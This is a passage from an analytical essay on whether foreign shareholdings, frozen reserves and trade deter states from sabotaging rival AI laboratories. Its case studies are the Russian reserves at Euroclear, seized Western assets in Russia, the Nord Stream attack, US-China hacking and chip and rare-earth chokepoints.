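| $1,000 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| $300 billion | $10 billion | $2.2 billion |
| $50 billion | $5 billion | nothing |

Sabotage that cuts the laboratory's value to $300 billion costs the shareholder $7.8 billion and the lender nothing. The lender has a reason to oppose an attack only if it would leave the laboratory unable to pay its debts. If the laboratory doubles in value, the shareholder gets some compensation for losing the race, but the lender gets none.

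Lenders have more reason than shareholders to want a laboratory to be careful. Suppose the laboratory can choose between a cautious plan that would make it worth $500 billion and a gamble with an even chance of making it worth $2,000 billion or $50 billion. The gamble raises the expected value of the shareholder's stake from $4.4 billion to $10.6 billion, but lowers the lender's from $10 billion to $7.5 billion. Owning shares may therefore deter a rival from sabotaging the laboratory, but also give it a reason to want the laboratory to take reckless gambles.

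Debt is also easier than shares to give up before an attack. A lender can wait for repayment and decline to lend again, as China may have done with agency bonds in 2008. Shares have no repayment date, so a shareholder has to find a buyer.

The United States has accepted Chinese loans more readily than Chinese ownership. In September 2008 the state fund China Investment Corporation offered to invest in the failing insurer AIG, but the US Treasury refused, according to a court document described in Institutional Investor. China does own American shares, worth $221 billion in June 2012. EconoTimes' *Treasury Data Show Mainland China's U.S. Securities Holdings Fell 31%* (2026) reports that the value of these shares has risen slightly over the past decade, while its holdings of long-term American debt have fallen. If 1 per cent of the 2012 total were invested in a single AI laboratory, sabotage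 that halved the laboratory's value would cost China only about $1.1 billion.

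## Russia and the West after February 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and within days Western governments blocked Russia's central bank from using the reserves it held with them. Russia later took control of Western companies' property in Russia. Each side owned so much in the other's territory that the conflict is the best recent evidence of whether owners can expect to keep foreign assets when relations collapse.

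### The reserves at Euroclear

A central bank keeps reserves of gold and foreign money to support its currency and pay for imports in an emergency. According to Xinhua's *Most frozen assets returned to Russia* (2026), the European Union and G7 countries froze about €260 billion ($300 billion) of Russia's reserves, including €210 billion in the EU. Other estimates are as high as €300 billion.

Most of the European part is at Euroclear, a Brussels company that holds securities for banks and governments and settles trades in them. *The Euroclear Saga* (Balliauw, 2026) puts the central bank's share there at about €185 billion. Euroclear's *Results for the first half year ended 30 June 2026* (2026) gives €202 billion for all sanctioned Russian assets, out of a total balance sheet of €241 billion. The Russian part was €204 billion by the end of September, according to РИА Новости's *Euroclear на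 конец сентября хранил 204 миллиарда евро российских активов* (2026).

As the bonds Russia held matured, the borrowers repaid Euroclear, which could not pass the cash on to Russia. Euroclear invested it and earned €2.3 billion in interest in the first half of 2026. Under EU law these earnings do not belong to Russia, although it still owns the reserves. In June 2024 the G7 countries agreed to lend Ukraine $50 billion, to be repaid from these earnings, according to a legal analysis by the Kyiv School of Economics (KSE, 2025). The EU had received €8 billion by August 2026, according to EEAS's *EU receives €1.4 billion in revenue from immobilised Russian assets* (2026).

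At first the freeze expired every six months unless EU members renewed it, so a veto by Hungary or Slovakia could have released the money, as The Moscow Times (2025) reported. In December 2025 the EU banned transfers of the money, with no fixed end date. *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) calls the ban "temporary, reversible and under periodic review". The EU is to lift it once Russia ends the war, pays reparations that allow Ukraine to rebuild, and no longer seriously threatens the EU's economy.

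### The dispute over confiscation

In September 2025 the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, proposed lending Ukraine €140 billion with the frozen Russian assets as collateral. Merz wrote that this would leave Russia's property rights intact, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). In the European Commission's version, the "reparations loan", Ukraine would repay only after Russia had paid reparations. But if the EU had to return the assets and Russia had paid nothing, European taxpayers would have to replace the money.

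Belgium feared that it would have to pay the bill alone. Under a 1989 investment treaty, Russia could take an expropriation claim to arbitration, and Balliauw reports that an award of several hundred billion euros could have bankrupted Belgium. At a summit in December 2025, Belgium obtained most of the guarantees it had asked for. The plan still failed, because Italy's prime minister could not have got an unlimited guarantee through parliament and France then joined the opponents. The EU borrowed €90 billion for Ukraine instead. Dixon, Buchheit and Singh (2026) point out in *EU should move Russian account out of Belgium to gain strategic options* that the EU reserved the right to repay that loan from the Russian assets if Russia refuses to pay reparations.

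The dispute resumed in August 2026, when Sweden, the Netherlands, Spain and Poland asked the EU to look again at using the assets. The Insider's *EU renews work on plan to use frozen €200 billion* (2026) describes one option, moving the money from Euroclear to a separate EU body. Dixon and colleagues argue that this would not be expropriation because Russia would still own the account. Euroclear's chief executive, Valérie Urbain, warned in November that such a move could bankrupt the company, according to the Russian newspaper Ведомости (2026).

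In October, American officials proposed releasing some of the frozen Russian assets into an arrangement run by Washington to revive peace talks, but European officials refused, according to NV's *Washington wants Europe to unblock frozen Russian assets* (2026). In November, the EU's ambassador to Ukraine said the assets would stay out of talks on the next long-term budget, and the Commission proposed another €45 billion loan the same day (Shandra, 2026, *EU ambassador says Russia's frozen assets will stay off the table*). On 3 December, the Russian newspaper Известия (2026) reported that the Dutch foreign ministry had acknowledged a lack of progress on confiscation.

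Russia's central bank sued Euroclear in Moscow for about €200 billion and won in May 2026, and Euroclear lost its appeal in July. EU law does not recognise the judgment, but Russia could try to enforce it in countries outside the EU where Euroclear has assets. Коммерсантъ's *Echos* (2026) reports that a week after the appeal the EU gave European courts the power to forbid such attempts.

### Western property in Russia

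BP's stake in Rosneft, Russia's state-controlled oil company, is the clearest case involving equity. Three days after the invasion, BP (2022) announced that it would give up its 19.75 per cent stake and that its two directors would leave the board. It recorded a loss of $24.4 billion. According to Sharecast's *BP to offload stake in Russia's Rosneft*, BP expected about $14 billion of the loss to come from the value of the shares and about $11 billion mainly from exchange-rate losses since 2013. The $14 billion is a better measure of what the invasion cost BP, because the exchange-rate losses had been building up since long before it.

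*BP's long stay in Russia* (Crawford, 2025) reports that talks with at least two possible buyers from the Middle East failed and that BP still owned its Rosneft stake in August 2025. BP says that the Russian government can in effect veto any buyer. The campaign group Global Witness estimated BP's Rosneft dividends for the first nine months of 2022 at £580 million, but BP told Fortune (2022) that it had received none since February and expected none. Leave Russia quotes Rosneft's chief executive, Igor Sechin, as calling BP a "shadow shareholder" that keeps its rights and dividends. Much like Russia's central bank, BP owns an asset that it can neither use nor sell.

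Russia went further with companies operating on its territory. A decree of April 2023 let the state take "temporary" control of property from unfriendly countries, and Russia first used it on two power companies, Finland's Fortum and Germany's Uniper. In July it took over the local businesses of the French food company Danone and the Danish brewer Carlsberg. Danone had been planning a sale that it expected to cost it up to €1 billion, according to Fortune (2023). Carlsberg had already signed a deal to sell its Russian brewer, Baltika, according to Interfax's *Russia takes over management of Baltika, Danone's subsidiary*. Fortune (2023) reported that a nephew of the Chechen leader Ramzan Kadyrov became head of Danone Russia and that an ally of President Putin took charge of Baltika.

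bne IntelliNews' *Russia grabs Danone and Carlsberg assets as exit window shuts* (2023) called this nationalisation in practice. Carlsberg nevertheless kept enough of its rights to sell Baltika in December 2024 to a company owned by two Baltika employees. It also received Baltika's shares in Carlsberg's businesses in Azerbaijan and Kazakhstan. In a company statement quoted by The Moscow Times (2024), its chief executive called the sale "the best achievable outcome" in the circumstances.

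Foreign leasing companies owned more than 400 airliners in Russia, worth about $10 billion. EU sanctions required them to end their leases by 28 March 2022. Russia banned the export of the aircraft on 10 March and soon let its airlines register them locally, so most never came back. The owners have since recovered part of their losses. In 2023 the largest of them, AerCap, accepted $645 million from a Russian insurer for 17 aircraft and some engines. In June 2025 a London court ordered AerCap's own insurers to pay it about $1 billion more.

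Companies that wanted to leave Russia had to sell cheaply. From December 2022 the government required a discount of at least half the market value, and in October 2024 it raised the minimum discount to 60 per cent and the exit levy to 35 per cent of market value. The seller of a business worth $100 million could then receive at most $40 million, or $5 million if it paid the levy.

The United States has put similar pressure on the Russian oil company Lukoil, whose foreign businesses it sanctioned. In November 2026 a group that included a US government fund agreed to swap $10 billion of Lukoil's securities for those businesses, subject to US Treasury approval, according to the Russian outlet РБК (2026).

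### Freezing compared with confiscation

A government can offer to return a frozen asset as part of a deal, but not once it has confiscated the asset and spent the money. Balliauw makes the related point that Ukraine could not use the same assets for both the war and reconstruction.

Suppose a state owns $100 billion of shares in companies in a rival's country and attacks the rival. If the rival freezes the shares, the attacker thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of getting them back if it stops the attack and a 10 per cent chance if it continues. If the rival confiscates the shares, the attacker loses them whether or not it stops.

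| | Freeze | Confiscation |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss if the attacker stops | $40 billion | $100 billion |
| Expected loss if the attacker carries on | $90 billion | $100 billion |
| Reason to stop after attacking | $50 billion | none |

Confiscation is therefore the stronger threat before an attack, but a freeze is more useful for ending one. How useful it is depends on the terms for returning the asset. In February 2025 the World Bank and its partners estimated that rebuilding Ukraine would cost $524 billion over ten years. If Russia had to pay all of that to recover its $300 billion in reserves, the reserves alone would give it no reason to accept.

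### Whether Russia expected the freeze

The reserves did not deter the invasion. Russia's leaders may have thought Ukraine was worth losing the money, or they may not have expected to lose it. Balliauw finds it a mystery that Moscow left so much abroad, and concludes that it expected a short war and a weak Western response. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said in March 2022 that nobody predicting Western sanctions could have imagined the freeze. Lavrov had reason to portray the freeze as an outrage, but Western leaders had not publicly named the reserves as a target when they threatened severe sanctions before the invasion.

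The United States had already frozen the reserves of other countries, including Afghanistan's in August 2021. Russia could have seen the danger, although nobody had done this to so large an economy. Surprise is a good explanation for why its money was still in Europe. But a warning might not have prevented the war, since Russia could have moved the money and then invaded.

Russia has fought for more than four years while its frozen reserves remained recoverable in principle, which suggests that they had limited influence on it. Russia may care more about Ukraine than about the money, or it may doubt that the EU would ever return it. Ending a war is also harder for a government than not starting one, so a sum that failed to stop Russia in 2023 might have had more influence in January 2022, before the invasion.

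### What moving out of dollars shows

Russia had been preparing for American sanctions for years. Over two months in the spring of 2018, it cut its holdings of US Treasury bonds from $96 billion to $15 billion. The dollar share of its reserves fell from 46 per cent in mid-2017 to about 11 per cent at the start of 2022. By then euros made up roughly 34 per cent, gold 22 per cent and the Chinese renminbi 17 per cent.

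Western governments could not reach Russia's gold and renminbi, worth about $240 billion, but they could reach its euros. Russia seems to have prepared for the United States to act alone, and to have misjudged whether Europe would join in. The West therefore gained most of its power over Russia's reserves by acting together.

The episode also shows how an owner can weaken a deterrent in advance. Russia could sell Treasury bonds within weeks, and each sale left the United States with less to freeze. Such sales can be a warning that a state is preparing for conflict, but they are hard to interpret because a state that only fears sanctions would do the same.

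### Whether companies restrained their governments

Western companies' property in Russia did not stop their governments from imposing sanctions in 2022. BP's stake was one of the largest foreign investments in the country, yet Britain joined the freeze within days. Shareholders bore most of the loss, and the British government was pressing BP to leave.

The same kind of exposure seems to have mattered more in December 2025, when European leaders were deciding whether to use the frozen money. Balliauw reports that in the final discussion many leaders feared Russia would retaliate against their countries' companies in Russia. Governments knew by then what the penalty would be, because Russia had already taken over Danone's and Carlsberg's businesses there, and in September 2025 Putin had signed a decree to speed up the sale of seized assets. But they also had an easy alternative in the €90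 billion loan, and Belgium's legal worries might have blocked the plan even if no European companies had remained in Russia.

The frozen reserves may have protected Western companies. *Euroclear can offset its assets seized by Russia with Russia's assets -EU* (Strupczewski, 2025) reports that the EU's economy commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, said institutions such as Euroclear could use the reserves to offset anything Russia seized. Belga's *Euroclear to transfer part of frozen Russian billions to Western clients* reports that in 2025 Euroclear prepared to pay Western clients about €3 billion from frozen Russian money. This weakens Russia's threat to seize Western assets, because each seizure reduces how much of its own money it can hope to recover. But the risk of losing the reserves did not stop Russia from taking property. Cleary Trade Watch (2023) cites media reports that one Russian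 takeover was retaliation for Finnish and German action against Russian assets.

Governments can also protect their own investors, as Britain did in 1914. Russia's central bank governor, Elvira Nabiullina, said Russian investors have recovered most of their assets frozen abroad, partly through substitute bonds, Xinhua reports. Those investors now have less financial reason to press for peace.

### Would a certain loss have deterred Russia?

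On a pessimistic reading, these events show that financial stakes disappear just when they are needed as a deterrent. Russia lost the use of its reserves within a week, and BP stopped receiving its dividends. Governments that watched this will discount their foreign holdings before the next crisis, so the risk of losing them will be less of a restraint. A government that has already frozen all of its rival's assets also has no further financial threat to make.

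The more hopeful reading is that 2022 tested only an unannounced punishment. A stake can deter its owner from attacking if the owner knows beforehand that it will lose the stake if it attacks and keep it if it behaves well. If the United States and Europe had declared in 2021 that they would freeze Russian reserves after an invasion, Russia would have had to count $300 billion, about a sixth of its annual national output, as part of the cost.

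The hopeful reading better explains why the money was still there, and the caution of European leaders in 2025 gives it some support. Its weakness is that announcing a penalty gives the owner time to move the asset. Russia could have replaced its euros with gold or renminbi, though selling so much quickly would have been expensive. An announced penalty works only on an asset the owner cannot easily move, and a government that expects to attack will avoid buying such an asset.

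### How other owners reacted

Central banks have bought more gold, which they can keep at home. They bought more than 1,000 tonnes each year from 2022 to 2024. At the end of 2024 gold made up 20 per cent of the world's official reserves at market prices, ahead of the euro at 16 per cent, according to a June 2025 report by the European Central Bank. Much of the rise in gold's share came from a higher gold price. In a World Gold Council survey published the same month, 43 per cent of central banks expected to add to their own gold within a year.

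Opponents of confiscation have warned of a larger flight from the euro. ICUV, a Ukrainian campaign group that favours using the assets, says they fear that other countries will withdraw their money from Belgium or the EU. Euroclear's figures show no general exit so far. Euroclear held more than €38 trillion in securities in early 2024 and more than €45 trillion in June 2026. Rising prices account for some of that growth, and private investors own many of the securities, so a withdrawal by a few central banks might not show in the total. The EU also has not confiscated the assets, which is the step opponents said would frighten investors.

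China reported buying gold in every month of 2025, while its reported holdings of US Treasury bonds continued to fall. The bonds it is thought to keep with European custodians are little safer if Europe and the United States act together, as they did against Russia. China has reduced the share of its wealth that it could lose in a conflict, but Western governments could still freeze far more of its assets than they could of Russia's.

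### Shares in a rival's AI company

A state that relies on shares in a rival's AI laboratory has to consider any dispute, not only sabotage, that might lead the rival's government to freeze them. A crisis over Taiwan could lead to a freeze while both laboratories were working normally. In the earlier calculation, h was the chance that the owner could still collect, and an owner with a 10 per cent stake in a $2,000 billion project could tolerate $300 billion of harm if h was 1. If the project takes five years and each year brings a 10 per cent chance of an unrelated crisis, the chance of getting through all five without one is 59 per cent.

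If the host confiscates the shares in any such crisis, h is 0.59 and the limit falls to about $218 billion. If it only freezes them and the owner has an even chance of recovering them, h is about 0.8 and the limit is about $259 billion. The prospect of recovery therefore raises the limit by about $41 billion, ignoring the cost of waiting.

The host government could therefore commit to freezing the shares in other disputes and confiscating them only after proven sabotage. If it confiscated them in a dispute over Taiwan, the owner would have no investment left to lose by sabotaging the laboratory. A freeze would preserve the deterrent only if the owner believed that avoiding sabotage improved its chance of getting the shares back. The owner would also have to trust the host not to invent an act of sabotage as an excuse to keep them.

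Frozen shares are also easier to devalue than frozen reserves. A frozen bond eventually turns into a known amount of cash, as Russia's did at Euroclear. While a rival's shares in an AI laboratory were frozen, the laboratory could issue new shares to other investors or transfer its best model to another company. The rival might then recover all its shares after they had lost most of their value.

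## Nord Stream and covert attacks

Russia invaded Ukraine openly, so Western governments knew at once whose reserves to freeze. Seven months later, on 26 September 2022, explosions badly damaged the Nord Stream gas pipelines under the Baltic Sea, and nobody claimed responsibility. The pipelines ran from Russia to Germany, and Russian and western European companies jointly owned two of the four pipes. The case therefore resembles a covert attack on a data centre that rivals share, though the attackers may have come from outside the partnership.

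### The pipelines and their owners

Nord Stream 1, a pair of pipes that opened in 2011 and 2012, once carried about half the gas Germany used in a year. It belongs to a Swiss company, Nord Stream AG. OpenSanctions lists the shareholders as Russia's Gazprom with 51 per cent, Wintershall Dea and E.ON of Germany with 15.5 per cent each, and Gasunie of the Netherlands and ENGIE of France with 9 per cent each. According to Nord Stream's *Our Shareholders*, the Russian state owns just over half of Gazprom, so it has an indirect share of only about a quarter of Nord Stream 1's profits, although it controls the majority owner. Gazprom owns all of Nord Stream 2, the second pair of pipes, which never entered service because Germany suspended its approval two days before Russia invaded Ukraine.

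The explosions tore open both pipes of Nord Stream 1 and one of Nord Stream 2, and damaged the fourth pipe without causing a leak. Nobody has repaired the broken pipes. Stöber (2026) reports in *Nord-Stream-Vertreter erhielten Einblick in sensible Akten* that the two companies put their loss at more than half a billion euros.

Nord Stream was delivering no gas when it was attacked. Russia had cut the flow through Nord Stream 1 to about a fifth of capacity by late August, and on 2 September Gazprom shut it down indefinitely, blaming a leak. The attack destroyed the chance of restarting the pipeline, which Germany had planned to keep using until 2024.

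### The accusations and the trial in Hamburg

Several Western countries initially blamed Russia, and Russia accused American and British intelligence. According to the barristers' group Brick Court Chambers, experts for both sides in a London insurance case agreed that there were only four possible culprits: the Russian state, the American state, the Ukrainian state, and Ukrainians acting without their government.

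German prosecutors blame the Ukrainian state for the Nord Stream attack. They allege that Serhii K., then a Ukrainian army officer, led six others who attacked the pipelines from a rented yacht (Ford, 2026, *Nord Stream blast ordered by Ukraine, say German prosecutors*). K. denies the allegation. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has denied any Ukrainian role, and *Ukraine denies involvement in Nord Stream blasts* (Taha, 2026) reports that Ukraine's prosecutor general also denied it in July and proposed a joint investigation with Germany.

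Italian police arrested K. in August 2025, almost three years after the explosions. Germany's Federal Court of Justice kept him in custody that December. The court found it highly probable that a foreign state had commissioned the attack, given its professionalism and political aim (BGH, 2025). The defence argued that K. was immune if he had acted for a state, but the court held that this immunity does not cover covert sabotage abroad. It also held that civilian infrastructure does not become a lawful target in war just because the enemy earns money from it. Someone who sabotages a foreign data centre on a government's orders could therefore face a German prison, whatever happens to trade between the two countries.

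The trial opened on 14 October 2026, according to Associated Press' *Former Ukrainian officer goes on trial over Nord Stream gas pipeline blasts* (2026). Later that month the court refused to drop the case. The defence had complained that secrecy rules prevent K. from speaking, according to Radio Hamburg's *Prozess um Nord-Stream-Anschlag wird nicht eingestellt*. By early December the court had held almost a third of its planned hearings. The hearings are scheduled to run until June 2027, and there is no date for a verdict, according to the pro-government Russian newspaper Известия.

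Investigators could not always get custody of the suspects they identified. Poland refused to extradite an alleged diver. The Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, had publicly opposed extradition before the Polish court ruled, according to a parliamentary question recorded by the Bundestag (2026). Croatian police arrested the same man in August 2026. A Croatian court approved his extradition in September, but his lawyer said he would appeal, according to the Associated Press's *Croatian court approves extradition of Nord Stream blast suspect to Germany* (2026).

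### Whom the shared ownership restrained

Joint ownership can restrain only the owners, and it did not restrain Russia for long. The fullest account of the suspects' motives is Moulder (2026), the July 2026 judgment in the insurance case *Nord Stream AG v Lloyd's Insurance Company S.A*. Expert witnesses for both sides accepted that before the invasion Russia had no motive to destroy the pipelines. Dominick Donald, the insurers' expert, said this was because the pipelines were Russia's main source of leverage over Germany. That leverage largely disappeared once Germany had decided to give up Russian gas. Donald thought Russia might then have destroyed the pipelines to punish Germany, even if doing so also did Russia some harm.

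The insurers' own lawyers called Russia an unlikely culprit. But nobody disputes that Gazprom stopped the gas, even though it had four European partners in Nord Stream 1. A stake restrains its owner only while the owner still expects to gain from it. The earlier calculation accounted for this with h.

The other suspects owned no part of the pipelines, and some of their possible motives existed only because the pipelines tied Russia to Germany. German prosecutors say the attackers wanted to stop the gas permanently and deprive Russia of money for the war. Breaking the pipelines would have weakened Russia's leverage over Germany, and Ukraine stood to earn more from gas crossing its territory. K.'s lawyer told the Hamburg court that Russia had used the pipelines as a "weapon" (AFP, *Trial defence says Russia used Nord Stream pipelines as 'weapon'*, 2026). The United States had long opposed the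 pipelines because they made Europe more dependent on Russia.

These motives were years old by 2022. Fear of how Russia would react seems to have held outsiders back. Donald argued that Ukraine had avoided giving Russia an excuse to escalate, and that the invasion was the escalation it had feared. Timothy Less, the pipeline company's expert, thought an attack could have happened without the invasion and pointed to reports of a Ukrainian plan from 2014. Moulder found Donald more convincing because, even if the plan existed, nobody carried it out for eight years.

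A data centre owned jointly by American and Chinese companies could attract attacks by outsiders in the same way. A third country might fear that the partnership would shut it out of advanced AI, or that one partner would use the arrangement to control the other. If that country owned no shares in the data centre, it would lose no investment by attacking it. A more valuable partnership would give the two owners more reason to protect it, but could also make it a more attractive target for everyone else. The owners would therefore also need good security and a credible threat of retaliation.

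### Deterring an attacker who stays hidden

Equity has one potential advantage over trade against covert attacks. The argument runs as follows:

1. If an attack does not itself interrupt trade, the attacker loses trade only if the victim cuts it off.
2. The victim has to identify the attacker before it can do that, and must then be willing to act.
3. A covert attacker expects to stay hidden, so it gives little weight to the trade it might lose.
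4. A stake in the victim falls in value when the victim is damaged, whoever did the damage.
5. A large enough stake can therefore deter an attacker who is certain of never being caught.

Suppose a state earns $200 billion from trade with its rival and thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the rival will identify it as the attacker. If identification always ended the trade, the expected loss would be $10 billion. Now suppose the state also owns 5 per cent of a laboratory worth $1,000 billion, and the attack would cut the laboratory's value by 30 per cent. The state would lose $15 billion on its shares even if nobody suspected it.

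Trade deters sabotage even less if the victim would hesitate to cut it off, which the second premise allows for. Germany was still one of Ukraine's biggest military backers in July 2026, when its prosecutors publicly blamed Ukrainian authorities for the Nord Stream attack. The headline of Meduza's *Germany has stood by Ukraine throughout Russia’s invasion* (2026) suggests that the trial may yet test that support. Germany has its own reasons to want Ukraine to hold out against Russia, so punishing Ukraine would also hurt Germany. The more a victim needs the attacker, the less believable its threat to end the relationship. If the rival in the example had only an even chance of acting on what it learned, the expected trade loss would fall to $5 billion.

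Insurance could invalidate the fourth premise, because the laboratory's shares would fall by less if it could claim for the damage. Nord Stream AG could not claim, because Moulder held that the war was a significant cause of the attack whichever suspect was responsible. The policies also separately excluded damage ordered by a government, as the barristers' group 7KBW explains. In peacetime, insurers would have to rely on a government exclusion like this, and they might have to pay for a deniable attack because they could not prove that a government was involved.

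The argument also assumes that the attacker is a single decision-maker with a single budget. A state's investment fund may own the shares while an intelligence agency plans the attack, and the agency's budget does not shrink when the fund loses money. The shares would deter such an attack only if an official responsible for both the fund and the agency had to approve it and was told what the shares were worth.

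A lock-up can stop an owner from selling before it attacks, but not from betting that the price will fall. If the state in the example kept its $50 billion of shares and bet $60 billion against them, a 30 per cent fall would lose it $15 billion on the shares and gain it $18 billion on the bet. A bet that large would be hard to hide, though a state could spread it across many brokers and related companies. Suspicious trading can also expose an attacker. In April 2017 a man bombed the bus of the football club Borussia Dortmund after buying options that would pay out if the club's shares fell, and the purchases helped police find him.

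A stake is least effective at deterring small, hidden attacks, for which a new deterrent is most needed. If an attack delayed the laboratory's next model by a few weeks, the laboratory's value might fall by 2 per cent, costing the state $1 billion. The same few weeks could be worth far more to a competitor that released its own model first. If the laboratory kept the delay secret, its share price might not fall at all.

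Owning shares in the target can make an attacker look less suspicious. The insurers' lawyers doubted that Russia was to blame partly because it seemed to have little reason to destroy its own pipelines. Suppose retaliation would cost the state $200 billion, and its shareholding reduced the chance of investigators identifying it from 20 per cent to 10 per cent. The expected penalty would fall by $20 billion, more than the $15 billion the state would lose on the shares. Investigators should not rule out a suspect just because it lost money.

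Despite these weaknesses, equity adds some deterrence that trade cannot. It would deter sabotage best if the owner could not sell or hedge its shares, and if the official who approved the sabotage were also held accountable for the loss.

### Trade and hacking between states

The studies of trade and military disputes leave out hacking, so they cannot show whether trade deters it. *International Trade and Cyber Conflict* (Akoto, Journal of Peace Research, 2021) breaks trade into components and examines how they relate to state-sponsored cyberattacks, because a single total could hide opposite effects. If one country sells oil to another in exchange for machinery, for instance, neither has much use for the other's trade secrets. But if both sell advanced chips, their companies compete directly, and a stolen design is worth most to a competitor. American and Chinese AI developers are much closer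 to the second case.

Statistical studies of covert attacks can count only those that someone has discovered and traced to a state. *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict between Rival Antagonists* (Valeriano and Maness, 2014) found known cyber conflict between only 20 of 126 pairs of rival states from 2001 to 2011. Some of the other pairs may have hidden their operations better. Trade could also distort the count, because a government may prefer not to accuse a valuable trading partner in public, and extensive trade would then appear to reduce hacking even if it reduced only the accusations.

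The United States and China traded heavily throughout a long series of computer intrusions. In September 2015 their presidents agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its own companies. The agreement did not cover sabotage or spying for national security. President Obama had authorized sanctions on foreign hackers that April, and by August American newspapers were reporting plans to use them against Chinese companies.

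This is the best evidence that an economic threat can restrain hacking. The United States had already shown that it could identify culprits by charging Chinese officers by name, and the threatened penalty would have fallen on companies that profited from the theft. But intrusions by suspected Chinese groups had been declining since mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, according to *Red Line Drawn*, a report by the security company FireEye (2016). China was also reorganising its armed forces, which may have disrupted military hackers or moved the work to more skilful ones. In November 2018 a senior official at the US National Security Agency said that China was breaking the agreement. By then the two countries were in a tariff war, so China may have felt that it had less trade left to protect.

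A later campaign came closer to sabotage. In February 2024 American security agencies reported that Chinese state hackers, whom Microsoft had named Volt Typhoon, had entered the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had been in some of them for at least five years. The agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt services in a crisis or war. China denied responsibility, but The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had indirectly admitted a role at a private meeting and linked the hacking to American support for Taiwan.

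During those five years, trade in goods between the United States and China reached a record of about $690 billion, in 2022. If the American account is right, this trade did not stop China from preparing for sabotage. It may have helped to stop China from going further, since there is no public evidence that Volt Typhoon has shut down an American service, but fear of war would explain that restraint equally well. The United States named China as the culprit but did not end the trade. A government watching this could reasonably conclude that it can gain access to a rival's infrastructure at little economic cost, as long as it does not use that access.

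### Telling sabotage from an accident

The Nord Stream attackers hid their identity but could not hide the attack, because instruments recorded the explosions and the damage was plainly deliberate. Someone sabotaging an AI project could hide both their identity and the fact that an attack had taken place.

Only deliberate damage to the project counts as sabotage. Copying a model does not, because the owner still has a working one, and neither does hiring away the owner's researchers. Entering a network is harder to classify, because an intruder who came to spy may later decide to do damage, and the owner cannot tell from the intrusion alone whether the intruder intends to do so.

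Training runs are also interrupted often without sabotage. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training, or almost eight a day, and attributes about 78 per cent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. A saboteur who caused one extra interruption a week would have raised the total by less than 2 per cent.

The cause of damage can be disputed even when there is physical evidence. Surveyors found a dent in one of the Nord Stream 1 pipes about a month after the explosions. The pipeline company suggested possible causes including a ship's anchor, while the insurers blamed another explosive device. After hearing expert evidence, Moulder decided that an explosion was more likely than not the cause. That standard is enough to settle an insurance claim, but a government would want more certainty before it retaliated against a nuclear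 power.

Suppose that 1 in 100 serious failures at AI laboratories is sabotage, and that investigators recognise 90 per cent of sabotage but also mistake 5 per cent of accidents for it. Out of 1,000 failures, they would identify 9 attacks and report about 50 accidents as attacks, so only about 15 per cent of their accusations would be right. If the host government confiscated a rival's shares after each accusation, the rival would probably lose them for something it had not done, and behaving well would no longer protect its investment.

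A shareholder harmed by a failure it did not cause has good reason to help find the cause, but its help may be unwelcome. Denmark and Sweden closed off the Nord Stream sites while they investigated, and Nord Stream AG could not begin its own inspections until late October in the Swedish area and mid-November in the Danish one. The court in Hamburg refused to let the two pipeline companies join the prosecution as co-plaintiffs. They instead claimed €50,000 in damages from K., which allowed them to request the investigation files, and German prosecutors gave them access. Stöber reports that K.'s lawyers objected that companies under Russian state control could now see sensitive information about him and his family.

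The same conflict would arise after a suspicious failure at a laboratory with a foreign shareholder. The records that could clear the shareholder might also reveal how the laboratory trains its models and where its security is weak. An independent investigator trusted by both governments could examine the records and report only the cause.

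## Chips, Taiwan and rare earths

Germany replaced the gas that Nord Stream had carried, at great expense but within about a year. Nobody could replace Taiwan's most advanced chip plants or China's rare-earth refineries that quickly. The United States can block much of China's access to those plants, and China controls the refineries, so each can hurt the other without military force.

### How an AI chip is made

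A chokepoint is a supply that one party controls and others cannot soon replace. Edward Fishman argues in *Foreign Affairs* that a country needs a near monopoly to control one, not just a lead in the market. The supply chain that brings AI chips to data centres has several chokepoints.

Nvidia, a Californian company with more than 85 per cent of the market for AI chips, designs them but owns no factories. It sends the designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which prints the circuits onto silicon. For the finest circuits, TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The finished processor then goes into a package with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor working. Packaging is also scarce, and Hart (2026) estimates in *TSMC's $265B Arizona Bet Reshapes Global AI Hardware Race* that Nvidia takes about 60 per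 cent of TSMC's capacity for the most advanced kind.

| Step | Main companies | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD | United States |
| Lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands, United States |
| Fabrication and packaging | TSMC | Taiwan, United States |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |

The United States appears in every row because its export rules also cover foreign goods made with American technology. China is not listed as a supplier in any row, but it could use force to stop the work in Taiwan.

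### China's position in rare earths

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals. Their ores are fairly common, but the metals are so chemically similar that separating them is slow and polluting, and most countries left the work to China. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) puts China's share of refining at more than 90 per cent. China also makes about nine-tenths of the strongest rare-earth magnets, which are used in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. Two of the metals, dysprosium and terbium, keep those magnets working at high temperatures.

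Chipmaking machines and hard disks also contain rare-earth magnets, but in small amounts. A shortage would stop car factories long before it stopped a training run. China's chokepoint therefore threatens American industry and arms production much more than American AI, whereas the American chokepoint directly targets Chinese AI.

### The silicon shield

The journalist Craig Addison popularised the phrase "silicon shield" around 2000 for the claim that Taiwan's chip plants protect it from invasion. The argument is that China needs the chips, and a war would stop the plants even if no missile hit them, because they depend on foreign machines, spare parts and engineers. The United States also needs the chips, which gives it a reason to defend the island. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, warns that this dependence could become a trap for the United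 States.

TSMC's chip plants are fragile. In August 2018 the company connected a new machine that carried a computer virus, which halted several plants for up to three days. That was an accident, and a deliberate attack could do much more damage.

Wright, in *Mutually Assured AI Malfunction*, argues that American export controls have weakened the first part of the shield. When China had access to the best chips from Taiwan's plants, it had a reason to keep the plants working. Now that it can get those chips only on the black market, it would lose much less if the plants stopped. And if the United States seemed close to human-level AI, disabling the plants could become a Chinese goal in itself. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* similarly warns that Beijing might then act against Taiwan when it otherwise would not.

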